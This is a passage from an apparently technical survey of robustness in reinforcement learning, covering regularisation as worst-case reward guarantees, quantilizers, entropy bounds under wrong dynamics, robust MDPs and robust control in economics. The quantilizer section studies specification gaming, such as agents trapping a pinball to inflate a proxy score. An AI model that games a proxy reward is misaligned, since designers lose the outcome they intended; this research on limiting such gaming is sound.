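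Of these budgets, the KL row's allows the widest range of policies, because a ratio cap of 2 keeps the chi-squared divergence at or below 1, which in turn keeps the KL divergence at or below 0.693. But tightening the KL budget to 0.693 only lowers the row's first entry from 2.2 to 1.65. A chi-squared budget of 48.5 or a ratio cap of 221 would permit the full 2.2. The three penalties respond differently to rarity, and no single conversion between budgets removes that difference.

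The stricter penalties also limit a rare, excellent action as much as a rare action that the proxy overrates. If the one-in-1,000 action really were worth 10, an agent with a ratio cap of 2 would collect only 0.02 from it on average.

The α-divergences lie between these cases. For α above 1, Brekelmans and colleagues' formula for the conjugate raises large errors to the power α/(α − 1), which is 2 for chi-squared (α = 2) and 1.5 for α = 3. As α grows, the power falls towards 1, and the condition on the errors approaches a condition on their mean. As α falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and the formula becomes KL's exponential.

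Their plots seem to contradict this ordering because they have only two actions, with reference probabilities of one-half each or of two-thirds and one-third. At τ = 0.1, the set for α = 3 is smaller than the KL set, while the set for α = −1 is larger. A high α is severe only when the probability ratio is large, and in these examples the ratio can't exceed 3. The plots are therefore a poor guide to problems with thousands of possible actions.

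### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent that obeys a ratio cap by construction. Her "quantilizer" ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the main guarantee: the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. The cost can be any harm that the utility function leaves out, as long as it is never negative.

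The guarantee holds because choosing from the top tenth makes any action at most 10 times as likely, which multiplies any expected cost by at most 10. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. A strategy that took some action more than 10 times as often as the base distribution would break the guarantee if that action were the only costly one. Every strategy with the guarantee must therefore stay within this limit for each action, and the best one gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

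*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extended the theorem to proxies that underrate some actions. Suppose the average error under the base distribution is at most k, and the proxy never underrates an action by more than c. The quantilizer's expected error is then at most (k + c)/q − c. With k = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the bound is 0.02 if the proxy never underrates an action, but 1.02 if it may underrate actions by up to 1.

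Errors of opposite sign can cancel in the average. For example, the proxy might overrate half of the actions by 1.02 and underrate the other half by 1, which gives an average error of 0.01. If the overrated half ranks higher, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only from that half. KL and chi-squared are less vulnerable because an exponential average or a variance stays large when positive and negative errors cancel in the mean.

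Carey also proved that when underrating has no limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If instead overrating has a limit but underrating does not, either full optimisation or pure imitation has a guarantee at least as good as that of any quantilizer in between. So the theorem about a small mean error depends on knowing which way the proxy errs.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxy rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but received reward for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but received reward for leaning forwards. In the third, the proxy was the score in a pinball game, which an agent can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the human demonstrations with the highest proxy reward.

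In all three tasks, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning earned high proxy rewards but low true rewards, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theorem applied only to pinball, one of those two, so its assumptions did not predict where the method would work best. This may be because the agents had to learn the target distribution from a finite set of demonstrations, while the theorem assumes exact access to it.

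MIRI lists further limits. The guarantee depends heavily on the base distribution and is weak when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent is allowed to double the probability of an action at each of 10 steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions 1,024 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

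### Why entropy and KL give different sets

An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards the uniform policy yield the same optimal policy, but the corresponding sets of rewards differ. With entropy, the adversary's limit has no reference probabilities in it:

Σ exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≤ 1

With two actions, leaving the rewards unchanged gives a sum of 2, which exceeds this limit. Every term has to be below 1, so the adversary must raise every reward. Brekelmans and colleagues conclude that, on this reading, an entropy-regularised policy is robust only to increases in reward, which is not what a designer wants from robustness.

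The set's dependence on τ is just as odd. If the adversary raises two rewards equally, each must rise by at least 0.069 at τ = 0.1, 0.69 at τ = 1 and 6.9 at τ = 10. Eysenbach and Levine noticed that the set for a larger τ lies entirely inside the set for a smaller one and concluded, surprisingly, that more weight on entropy makes a policy robust to fewer rewards.

Brekelmans and colleagues trace the puzzle to a constant, τ·log n, by which the entropy objective exceeds the KL objective when there are n actions. In the two-action example at τ = 1, the entropy objective is 1.654, which is more than either action is worth, so no policy can earn that much unless the rewards rise. The guaranteed amount grows with τ, so the set of rewards that meet it shrinks. Subtracting the constant, or equivalently putting the uniform reference back into the limit, gives a set that includes the original rewards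 and grows with τ.

So the policy was never less robust at high τ, and only the number in the guarantee had changed. But covering more rewards is not always an improvement, because the guaranteed reward falls as the KL set grows, from 1.036 at τ = 0.1 to 0.961 at τ = 1 and 0.951 at τ = 10. Eysenbach and Levine similarly say that in many problems, an agent that has to be robust to everything must do nothing.

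### Does having a set prove anything?

Almost any policy has a guarantee of this kind. Brekelmans and colleagues note that one can interpret any stochastic policy as a response to an adversary, and that the same policy corresponds to different adversaries under different penalties. In the two-action example, even an agent that takes the worse action 90% of the time has a guaranteed reward over the KL set at τ = 1, though it is low, at 0.462.

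Eysenbach and Levine prove that, for any collection of rewards, there is a single reward whose entropy-regularised policy is also the best worst-case policy for the collection. The proof takes the best worst-case policy π* and uses log π*(a|s) as the reward. However, a designer would already need π* to write down this reward.

Saying only that a trained agent "is robust to a set of rewards" gives little information. The theorem's main result is that no other policy has a higher guaranteed reward over the same set. This is useful only if the set resembles the reward errors the designer expects.

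Comparing policies also requires the same set of reward errors for each policy, but some published sets depend on the policy. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) describes the KL penalty with a separate interval for each action. At τ = 1, the reward for an action may fall by at most log(π(a)/π0(a)) but may rise without limit. If the agent takes the action less often than the reference does, this bound is negative, so the reward has to rise.

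For the optimal policy in the example, this set contains all pairs in which both rewards are at least 0.961. Any policy would earn at least 0.961 on this set, so guaranteeing that amount is trivial. For the policy (0.9, 0.1), the first reward must be at least 0.512 and the second at least 2.409, so the set excludes the actual rewards, the second of which is 0.8. Comparing the two policies' guarantees would therefore mean comparing performance over two different sets of rewards. Derman and colleagues acknowledge that their sets for entropy and KL depend on the policy. They attribute this to the usual penalties, which apply to a policy as a whole and not to individual actions.

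The budget in Eysenbach and Levine's reward theorem has a similar effect because it is an average over the states the agent visits. The adversary can make a large change to the reward in a state that the agent visits 1% of the time, but the same change might exceed the budget if the agent spent most of its time there.

Brekelmans and colleagues apply a limit separately in every state, which gives a fixed set of rewards and leaves the guaranteed reward unchanged. For any policy, this set also contains all the rewards in the intervals above.

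Choosing a fixed set of reward errors first and deriving the penalty from it, as Derman and colleagues do, also avoids the problem. In the two-action example, suppose the squared errors sum to at most 0.25, which gives a penalty of 0.5·√(Σ π(a)²). Unlike the KL set at τ = 1, this set includes a drop of 0.5 in the first reward with no change in the second. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.734 and has a guaranteed reward of 0.630, compared with 0.615 for the KL-regularised policy and 0.6 for always taking the first action. Planning against such a set converges as fast as ordinary planning, so computation is not a strong reason to prefer KL.

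### Sets full of equivalent rewards

A uniform shift in one state belongs to a larger family of reward changes that affect no decision. Each change in this family adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ, called a potential, can be any function of the state. Along any path, the potential added at one step is subtracted at the next, so only −Φ of the starting state remains and every policy's total changes by the same amount. Researchers call this potential-based reward shaping and often use it to give an agent earlier feedback.

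Husain and colleagues derived the worst-case reward V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]. This reward consists only of a shaping term with potential Φ = −V, so it is equivalent to a reward of zero everywhere.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that standard uncertainty sets contain many duplicate rewards. They prove that any set that includes a small neighbourhood around some reward also includes a range of rewards that differ from that reward only by shaping. An algorithm that searches the set for the worst reward can waste effort moving among these duplicates. In theory nothing pushes the search in these directions, but noise in estimates from a limited number of episodes can.

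Their remedy is to group equivalent rewards and keep one representative from each group. In their example, an agent chooses once between two actions that lead to the same next state. Each action's reward can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the set of possible reward pairs is a square. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice, so pairs with the same difference are equivalent, and keeping one pair from each group reduces the square to a line segment. The representative can be the pair whose second reward is zero or the pair whose rewards average zero.

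The paper's central theorem is that this reduction leaves every policy's worst-case reward unchanged. The theorem requires the potential to be zero in the starting state, so that equivalent rewards give exactly equal totals. The two-action illustration does not meet this condition unless later rewards cancel the shift.

Without that cancellation, the reduction changes the problem. In the original square, the worst case is a reward of zero for both actions, so all policies are equally good. If the representatives have a second reward of zero, the worst case gives the first action a reward of −1, and the agent should always take the second action. If their rewards average zero, the agent should take each action half the time. Shifting the members of a set by different amounts can therefore change the best policy, although shifting a single known reward never does. Liu and colleagues impose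 the condition in practice by adding a term to the training loss.

Finding the representative of every reward that an adversary might consider would take a lot of computation, but the duality makes this unnecessary. For entropy and KL, Liu and colleagues prove that the worst case over the reduced set equals the usual regularised objective, computed with the representative of the original reward, minus a constant. For other convex penalties they prove only a lower bound. The algorithm therefore needs only one representative, the equivalent reward that is smallest under the measure that defines the uncertainty set. A neural network learns the potential from the agent's recent experience, and an ordinary policy update follows. Their proof that the whole procedure converges assumes that the loss for the potential is strongly convex, which it is not when a neural network represents the potential.

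Under the theorem's condition, the representative and the original reward give every policy the same expected total. The regularised objective and the guarantee are therefore also the same, so the reduction does not protect the agent against any additional error in the reward. Any advantage of the method must come from easier training.

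## Does a policy regulariser protect against wrong dynamics?

A policy regulariser protects only partly against wrong dynamics. If only the reward is wrong, the agent still visits the same states, but the value of each visit changes. Wrong dynamics lead the agent to different states, and the effect on its return depends on the rewards there. A penalty computed from the policy alone contains no information about those rewards. An entropy bonus does guarantee a lower bound on the agent's return when the dynamics change, but the bound is often low, and in some problems the bonus makes the agent more vulnerable.

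### A lower bound from entropy

Eysenbach and Levine proved such a floor for rewards that are always positive. Their agent has an entropy bonus with τ = 1 and trains on a pessimistic version of the true reward r:

(1/T)·log r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a)

T is the number of steps in an episode, and H(s′ | s, a) is the entropy of the next state under the nominal dynamics. The logarithm gives more weight to losses at low values, so a fall from 2 to 1 lowers the logarithm as much as a fall from 20 to 10.

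The proof converts a change in the dynamics into a change in the reward. Call the nominal dynamics p and the altered dynamics p̃. The expected return (total reward) under p̃ equals an average over episodes drawn from p, if one weights each episode by its probability under p̃ divided by its probability under p. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

log(return under p̃) ≥ log T + E_p[Σ (1/T)·log r − Σ log(p/p̃)]

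where both sums run over the steps of the episode. The last term has the form of an adversary who subtracts log(p/p̃) from the reward at each step, so the theorem about altered rewards applies. This subtraction depends on the next state as well as the action. The theorem therefore produces the entropy of both together, which is why the pessimistic reward includes the entropy of the dynamics. The result is

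return under p̃ ≥ T·exp(J − ε)

Here J is the entropy-regularised objective for the pessimistic reward under the nominal dynamics, and ε is the adversary's budget. In each state, the adversary spends

D(s) = log Σ p(s′ | s, a)/p̃(s′ | s, a)

with the sum over all actions and next states. The total over a nominal episode may be at most ε on average.

The published theorem leaves out the −ε, but the bound fails without it when the reward is always 1. The return is then exactly T under any dynamics, while the formula without −ε gives a larger value for any random policy, even if the return includes the entropy bonus.

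Suppose the agent pushes a puck once, using one of two kinds of push. Each reaches the goal with probability 0.9, for a reward of 10, and otherwise slips, for a reward of 1. The smallest budget that admits the nominal dynamics is log 4, or 1.386. If the success probability changes equally for both pushes, this budget admits every value from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Policy | Expected reward, nominal dynamics | Lower bound | Actual worst case |
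|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 9.1 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 9.1 | 3.80 | 4.92 |
| (1, 0) | 9.1 | 2.75 | 4.63 |

The three policies are equally good when the model is right. They differ in the worst case because the adversary has one budget for both actions. If the agent strongly favours one push, the adversary can use most of the budget to make that push fail.

### What the bound leaves out

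Eysenbach and Levine also calculate the budget as the policy's entropy plus a similar term for the adversary's dynamics, summed over the episode. For the even policy above, that is 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386. They conclude that the budget is at least the policy's entropy, and that a designer can enlarge the set by putting more weight on entropy.

That inequality alone does not show that the set is non-empty. No probability exceeds one, so each action contributes at least 1 to the sum in D(s). D(s) is therefore at least the logarithm of the number of actions, which is the maximum entropy a policy can have. In the puck example, a budget of 0.693 would exclude every possible dynamics, including the nominal one.

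In their worked example, the state is a single number. The next state is A·s + B·a plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and actions range from −10 to 10. The adversary shifts the next state by β and raises the standard deviation to √2. This uses β²/2 of the budget per step, plus a constant of about 4.6 (published as 5.6 because of an arithmetic error). The permitted shift therefore grows with the square root of the budget left after the constant. A budget of 6.6 per step allows a shift of 2, and a shift of 4 requires 12.6.

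The adversary has to add noise because, as Eysenbach and Levine point out, the penalty is infinite if the variance stays the same. This is true even at β = 0, so the set excludes the nominal dynamics, which is odd for a set of "similar" models.

A change that makes a possible move impossible also counts as infinitely large, because p̃ is then zero in the denominator. A barrier is such a change, so the theorem does not explain why some of the regularised agent's routes got past the barrier in the puck experiment. The explanation is simply that any run that never touches the altered part of the world is as likely after the change as before. If 30% of an agent's runs reach the goal by routes that avoid the barrier's position, at least 30% still succeed once the barrier is there.

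Eysenbach and Levine concede that their set of dynamics differs from the sets researchers usually study, such as those defined by KL divergence, and that entropy regularisation may not protect against the dynamics in those sets. They also concede that the pessimistic reward includes the entropy of the dynamics, which is hard to estimate unless the noise is the same everywhere.

The factor 1/T also makes the reward count for little next to the bonus for random actions. In an episode of 100 steps, doubling the reward at every step adds 0.693 to the objective, while choosing evenly between two actions at every step adds 69.3. An agent that followed the theorem literally would act almost at random unless rewards differed by enormous factors. In practice, people train on the ordinary reward with a much smaller bonus, so the bound applies to a different reward from the one they care about.

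### Why no policy penalty is enough

Unlike in the case of rewards, the lower bound cannot be turned into an equality. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that if a penalty depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics, and is not always zero, then no uncertainty set of dynamics makes the worst-case return equal the nominal return minus that penalty for every reward function.

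If the reward is the same everywhere, the agent receives the same amount under all dynamics, so the worst case equals the nominal case and a penalty equal to the difference must be zero. Because the penalty does not depend on the reward, it must then be zero for every reward. This rules out entropy and KL penalties. For example, a policy of (0.9, 0.1) has a KL penalty of 0.368 against a uniform reference even when no change in the dynamics could reduce its return.

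The theorem is consistent with the lower bound, which is only an inequality. A regularised agent can still have the best worst-case policy in a particular problem, such as the even policy in the puck example.

In a second theorem, Ashlag and colleagues construct, for any penalty weight, a problem in which entropy regularisation worsens the average of the worst outcomes by an arbitrarily large amount. The agent chooses between a sure reward and a gamble with a slightly lower mean. An unregularised agent always takes the sure reward, but the regularised agent takes the gamble almost half the time, because the means are almost equal and the entropy bonus does not depend on how bad the gamble's losses are.

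Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 1, and the gamble gives −1,000 with probability 0.1 and 112.21 otherwise, for a mean of 0.99. At τ = 1, the regularised agent gambles 49.75% of the time. Its average reward is 0.995, almost the same as the unregularised agent's, but its average reward over the worst 5% of outcomes is −995.

A small error in the dynamics is enough to harm the regularised agent. If the probability of the loss is 0.11 instead of 0.10, the gamble is worth −10.1 on average, and the regularised agent earns −4.5 while the unregularised agent still earns 1. Randomness helped in the puck example because both actions were equally exposed to the adversary. Here the bonus shifts the agent away from an action with no exposure and towards one that is highly exposed.

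### Penalising the value function as well

A penalty that equals a worst case over dynamics therefore has to depend on the reward. The one that Derman and colleagues derived does so through the value function v, which lists the long-run value of every state. They start from a robust Markov decision process, in which the agent knows only that the reward and dynamics lie in some uncertainty set and maximises its worst-case return. In each state, the errors in the rewards may have a norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of at most κ_r, and the errors in the transition probabilities a norm of at most κ_P. The worst case then equals ordinary planning with this penalty in each state:

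‖π(·|s)‖·(κ_r + γ·κ_P·‖v‖)

The κ_r part is the penalty for reward errors described earlier. The κ_P part is new and grows with the value of the states the agent might fail to reach. Derman and colleagues call the result a "twice regularised" decision process because the penalty depends on both the policy and the values.

Suppose there are two possible next states, with values 10 and 0, γ = 0.9 and both radii at 0.1. The penalty is 1.0 for a policy that always takes one action and 0.71 for an even split between two. If both next states have value 10, the penalty for always taking one action rises to 1.37, although confusing two equally good states does not reduce the return.

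This happens because the set includes "probabilities" that do not sum to one, so the adversary can remove some of the probability of reaching any state. Requiring the errors to sum to zero changes ‖v‖ to ‖v − mean of v‖. The penalty for a single action is then 0.74 when the states are worth 10 and 0, and 0.1 when both are worth 10. With this correction, the dynamics part vanishes under a constant reward, as the impossibility theorem requires.

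Planning stays fast because the formula already includes the solution to the adversary's problem. Standard robust planning repeatedly searches for the worst model in each state. Here the planner computes a norm and, at most, projects a vector onto the set of probability distributions, which takes time proportional to the number of actions. In a 5-by-5 grid, this cut one planning run from 118.6 seconds to 0.03 seconds.

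The proof that planning converges requires κ_P to be small. First, κ_P must be below (1 − γ)/(γ·√n), where n is the number of states. For γ = 0.99 and 100 states, this limit is about 0.001. Second, κ_P in each state is limited by the solution to a minimisation problem whose meaning Derman and colleagues call unclear. Because probabilities are never negative, the solution is the smallest transition probability from that state. In a grid world, where an agent cannot jump to distant squares, this is zero, so the proof allows no uncertainty about the transitions. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the method may still work where the proof does not apply.

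In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) extended the method to agents that learn from experience without a model, and proved that the basic version converges. They also found a way to estimate the value term when there are too many states to list. For reward errors alone, they gave a formula for improving the policy directly from samples of the nominal environment. Extending this formula to errors in the dynamics is harder because the penalty and the values depend on each other.

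### Separate choices in each state

These results assume that the adversary chooses separately in each state. Researchers call this property "rectangularity", because the full uncertainty set is then a product of smaller sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, distinguish three forms:

- In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for every state and action.
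- In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for every state, but one limit can cover all the actions there.
- In an r-rectangular set, every transition is a mixture of r shared distributions, and the adversary alters each of these separately.

Whether randomising helps depends on the form of the uncertainty set. If the adversary could lower each push's success probability to 0.5 independently, all three policies in the puck example would have a worst case of 5.5. More generally, an sa-rectangular problem always has a deterministic best policy. As with reward errors, randomising can help when one limit on the adversary covers several actions, so an argument for entropy based on uncertain dynamics relies on such a shared limit.

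Model errors are often linked across states. If a designer misjudges the friction of a floor, the estimate is probably wrong in the same direction everywhere. A rectangular uncertainty set also includes floors that are slippery in one square and sticky in the next, which makes the agent too cautious.

Dropping rectangularity makes the problem much harder. Kitamura and colleagues prove that with a finite list of possible dynamics, even finding an approximately best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. For example, if each step costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, total cost ranges from 0 to 10, and finding a policy within 3.6 of the best is NP-hard. The hard part is finding the policy, since one can evaluate a given policy quickly by trying every model on the list.

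They also give an example with only two models and three states. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Yet any small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so a method that improves the policy in small steps gets stuck there. This example refutes earlier published guarantees, including one from a paper that Kitamura led.

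If only the rewards are uncertain and the starting distribution covers every state, small policy improvements lead to the best worst-case policy, even when the reward errors are linked across states. The same is true for uncertain dynamics when the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular or r-rectangular. It is not known whether this holds for s-rectangular sets, although other planning methods can solve those problems efficiently.

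### Using a policy penalty and a dynamics adversary together

A designer can also keep the KL penalty and add an explicit adversary for the dynamics. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, do this for r-rectangular sets. The adversary may change each shared distribution by up to ρ in total variation, which is the largest amount of probability that it can move from some outcomes to others. The long-run value of an action is then its reward plus the worst-case value of the next state, and the agent's policy keeps its familiar form:

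π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s)·exp(q_worst(s, a)/τ)

The adversary lowers the values of actions that depend on fragile transitions, and the KL penalty sets how strongly the agent responds to the remaining differences in value. Gu and colleagues include the penalty mainly to make learning practical with many or continuous actions, and to keep the agent near an established safe policy. They prove that the average shortfall from the best policy falls with the square root of the number of training episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

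The gamble shows how much the choice of set matters. Suppose the adversary can change the outcome probabilities of each action by a KL divergence of up to 0.00054, the kind of limit that Kim and Sreenath use. It can raise the probability of the gamble's large loss from 0.10 to 0.11, but it cannot add a loss to the safe action, because that outcome was impossible there. The worst-case values are 1 for the safe action and −10.1 for the gamble, and the regularised agent gambles about 1.5 times in 100,000.

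With a total variation limit of 0.01 for each action, the adversary can also give the safe action a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The safe action's value becomes −9.0 and the gamble's becomes −10.1, so the agent gambles about a quarter of the time. A total variation limit covers new events such as breakdowns, which a KL limit excludes, but here it also makes the safe action look almost as bad as the risky one.

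### Rewarding variety in the states visited

An entropy bonus on actions does not necessarily make an agent visit a wider range of places. For example, two agents might reach a fork that leads to two corridors of ten squares each. The first picks a corridor at random and then walks straight ahead. The second always takes the left corridor, but in every square it chooses at random between two moves that have the same effect. The second agent earns the larger bonus because it makes ten random choices rather than one, but it never visits the right corridor.

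The second agent has far more total policy entropy than the first, 6.93 compared with 0.693. But if something blocks the left corridor, the second agent always fails, while the first succeeds half the time.

State entropy measures how evenly the agent's occupancy spreads over states. If we ignore the fork itself, it is log 20 = 3.00 for the first agent and log 10 = 2.30 for the second. The entropy of state-action pairs is the state entropy plus the average policy entropy. It is 3.00 for both agents, so a bonus for it would not favour the agent that can survive a blocked corridor.

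Ashlag and colleagues show that a bonus for state entropy also equals a worst case over rewards. With n states, occupancy d and a budget ε, the guaranteed reward is

E[r] − τ·(log n − H(d)) − ε

and the adversary's best move is to subtract τ·log(n·d(s)) + ε from the average reward in state s. Under policy entropy, the adversary's change in a state depends only on how the agent acts in that state. Under state entropy, it depends on how much of its time the agent spends there, so the adversary needs to know the agent's behaviour as a whole. For the second agent, it would subtract an extra 0.69τ in every square of the left corridor.

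As with a KL penalty, the set grows with the penalty weight. As τ goes to zero, the reward in each state may fall by at most ε. As τ goes to infinity, only the average fall across states has to stay within ε, so the adversary can concentrate its changes. For example, with two states, ε = 0.5 and the second state's reward unchanged, the first state's reward can fall by up to 0.57 at τ = 0.1, 0.83 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 10.

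For altered dynamics, state entropy again gives only a lower bound. With the return scaled to an average per step and d̃ for the occupancy under the altered dynamics, the worst-case return is at least

exp(E[log r] − τ·(log n − H(d)) − ε)

over all dynamics with τ·log((1/n)·Σ (d(s)/d̃(s))^(1/τ)) ≤ ε. This improves on the earlier bound in two ways. The nominal dynamics cost nothing and so always belong to the set, and the designer does not need to know the entropy of the dynamics. Adding policy entropy with the same weight leaves the set unchanged and lowers the bound. Ashlag and colleagues do not claim that their bound is tight, however, so policy entropy may still help.

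The bound covers changes that make a corridor harder to enter, but it still doesn't cover complete blockages. If a wall keeps the agent out of a square that it used to visit, d̃ is zero there and the cost is infinite at every τ.

State entropy is also harder to estimate than policy entropy. The usual estimate uses the distances between visited states, and with D-dimensional states its error shrinks as the number of episodes to the power −1/D. When D = 6, halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes, but only four times as many for policy entropy. If the agent estimates state entropy from a single episode, it can learn to follow one long, fixed route through as many squares as possible, because that route scores highest, even though a single obstacle can block it.

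## How do robust control and economics hedge against a wrong model?

Control engineers and economists usually penalise the adversary for each change it makes to the model and leave the agent unpenalised. This gives an exact worst case over models, which no penalty on the policy alone can do, because the adversary's best change depends on what the agent could lose. The modeller still has to choose how large the penalty should be, and economists have a statistical method for this.

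### An adversary who pays to change the odds

Let p be the nominal probabilities of an action's outcomes, and let V be the value of each outcome. The adversary may replace p with any distribution q, but a charge of θ·KL(q, p) then counts in the agent's favour. The action is therefore worth

min over q of E_q[V] + θ·KL(q, p)

The agent is cautious when θ is small, because the adversary faces only a small penalty for changing the model. When θ is very large, the adversary barely changes the model.

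Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, solve this problem with the same steps that produced the regularised policy. With λ again as the multiplier, those steps give

V(x) + θ·(log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for q(x) gives the worst-case model:

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(−V(x)/θ)

The adversary makes good outcomes less likely and bad ones more likely, by a factor that depends exponentially on their value. Dividing by Z = E_p[exp(−V/θ)] makes the probabilities sum to one, so log(q/p) = −V/θ − log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels E_q[V] and leaves −θ·log Z, which is

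−θ·log E_p[exp(−V/θ)]

Suppose the agent can have a sure 4 or a coin-flip for 10 or 0.

| θ | Worst-case chance of winning | Expected prize at those odds | Adversary's charge | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.19 | 1.64 | 2.83 | sure 4 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 4.50 | 0.25 | 4.75 | gamble |

The agent switches from the sure amount to the gamble at a θ of about 12.2.

Because the value is a minimum over all q, it also gives a guarantee for any true model m:

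E_m[V] ≥ −θ·log E_p[exp(−V/θ)] − θ·KL(m, p)

If the true chance of winning is 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.020. At θ = 50 the guarantee is 4.75 − 1.01 = 3.74, which is below the gamble's actual value of 4. The derivation does not depend on what is uncertain, so it also applies to the uncertain scores of a language model's reward model.

### The opposite sign from a policy penalty

A KL penalty on the policy also produces the logarithm of an average exponential, but with the opposite sign. Suppose the agent chooses between 10 and 0, with an even reference policy and τ = 5. The maximum of its regularised objective is τ·log E_π0[exp(r/τ)] = 7.17, and it takes the 10 with probability 0.88. If chance decides instead, with even odds and θ = 5, the adversary raises the probability of the 0 to 0.88, and the value is 2.83. The two values are equally far from the average of 5, because the agent and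 the adversary face the same penalty for shifting the odds but shift them in opposite directions.

Ortega and colleagues describe two extremes, a cooperative environment that always produces the best outcome for the agent and an adversarial one that always produces the worst.

The two weights also have opposite effects. Raising τ restrains the agent, whereas raising θ restrains the adversary and makes the agent bolder.

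The difference matters in the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a gamble that might lose 1,000. The entropy-regularised agent gambled almost half the time. With a penalty on the adversary instead, the agent values the gamble at −73.5 even at θ = 1,000, so it always takes the sure 1.

The exponential form is hard to replace for an agent that plans ahead. Rosas and colleagues point out that among averages that transform the values, take the mean and reverse the transformation, only the exponential family ensures that adding a known reward raises the average by exactly that amount. Adding a sure 100 to the coin-flip raises its value at θ = 5 from 2.83 to 102.83. Under a square-root transformation, the value rises from 2.5 to 104.94. A planner that works backwards from the last step needs the exponential family because it adds each known reward to the value of what follows. With other transformations,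 it has to keep track of the reward collected so far.

### Risk-sensitive control and its breakdown point

The same formula describes an agent that trusts its model completely but dislikes risk. Such an agent maximises the expectation of −exp(−V/θ), which ranks gambles in the same order as their worst-case values. When θ is large compared with the stakes, the formula gives approximately the mean minus variance/(2θ). For the coin-flip at θ = 50, that is 5 − 25/100 = 4.75.

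Engineers started from this version, which they call risk-sensitive control. Jacobson (1973) studied linear systems with normally distributed noise and an exponential of a quadratic cost. He found that the best controller also solves a deterministic game against an opponent who chooses the disturbances. Whittle (1981) extended the theory to controllers that see only noisy measurements and examined what happens when the aversion to risk becomes too strong.

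A single step is enough to show the effect. A system is 1 unit above its target. The controller adds a correction u, a random shock w with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 follows, and the cost is u² + (1 + u + w)². An ordinary controller chooses u = −0.5, however large the noise is. The risk-sensitive controller chooses

u = −k/(1 + k), where k = θ/(θ − 2)

This is −0.67 at θ = 4, −0.75 at θ = 3 and −0.92 at θ = 2.2. At the breakdown point, θ = 2, the average exponential becomes infinite for every u, because the exponential of the cost grows at least as fast as the probability of a large shock shrinks. The adversary can then make the objective arbitrarily bad, so the criterion no longer ranks one correction above another.

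Distrust of the model makes this controller act more forcefully. Hansen and Sargent complain that policy-makers sometimes assume that admitting uncertainty should instead make them passive. The right response depends on what is uncertain. Doubts about outside shocks strengthen the correction here, but doubts about the correction's effect can weaken it.

H-infinity control uses no probabilities. The disturbance is an unknown number h, which the opponent chooses to maximise the cost minus a penalty of (θ/2)·h². This penalty equals θ times the KL divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means are h apart. In the one-step example, the game gives the same correction as the risk-sensitive formula. At θ = 4, the corrected controller's cost is at most 0.67 + 2h² for every disturbance, compared with 0.75 + 2h² for the ordinary controller. An H-infinity designer looks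 for the smallest multiplier on h² for which such a bound exists. Here it is 1, which corresponds to the breakdown point θ = 2.

Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) reintroduced probabilities by letting the noise follow any distribution within a KL limit, and showed that risk-sensitive control solves the resulting problem. Hansen and Sargent, who began adapting these ideas to economics in the 1990s, describe this line of work as a response to the habit of assuming that shocks are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

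Economic problems also involve discounting. As QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture, explains, a 1999 version of the theory handles it in a way that keeps the best decision rule the same at every date. The value at each step is

U = r − γ·θ·log E_p[exp(−U′/θ)]

where U′ is the value at the next step. The adversary changes the odds afresh at each step, as in a robust Markov decision process, but pays a charge instead of staying inside a set.

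This approach does not protect against every model error. As with the KL limits on dynamics, the adversary cannot introduce an outcome that p rules out. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) identify a subtler limit in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*. In a continuous-time model with constantly arriving normal shocks, the adversary can change the average direction of movement at a finite penalty, but not its volatility. An observer could measure volatility exactly from an arbitrarily short stretch of continuous data, so a model with a different volatility would be easy to reject.

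### A penalty or a limit

Another version lets the adversary choose any model with KL(q, p) ≤ η without a penalty. Hansen and colleagues show that this version and the penalised one are related by convex conjugation. The worst-case value under the limit is the maximum over θ of the penalised value minus θ·η. For the coin-flip, a limit of η = 0.328 gives the same worst-case odds as θ = 5. The gamble is worth 1.19 under the limit, compared with 2.83 in the penalised version, because the penalty is no longer added to the agent's value.

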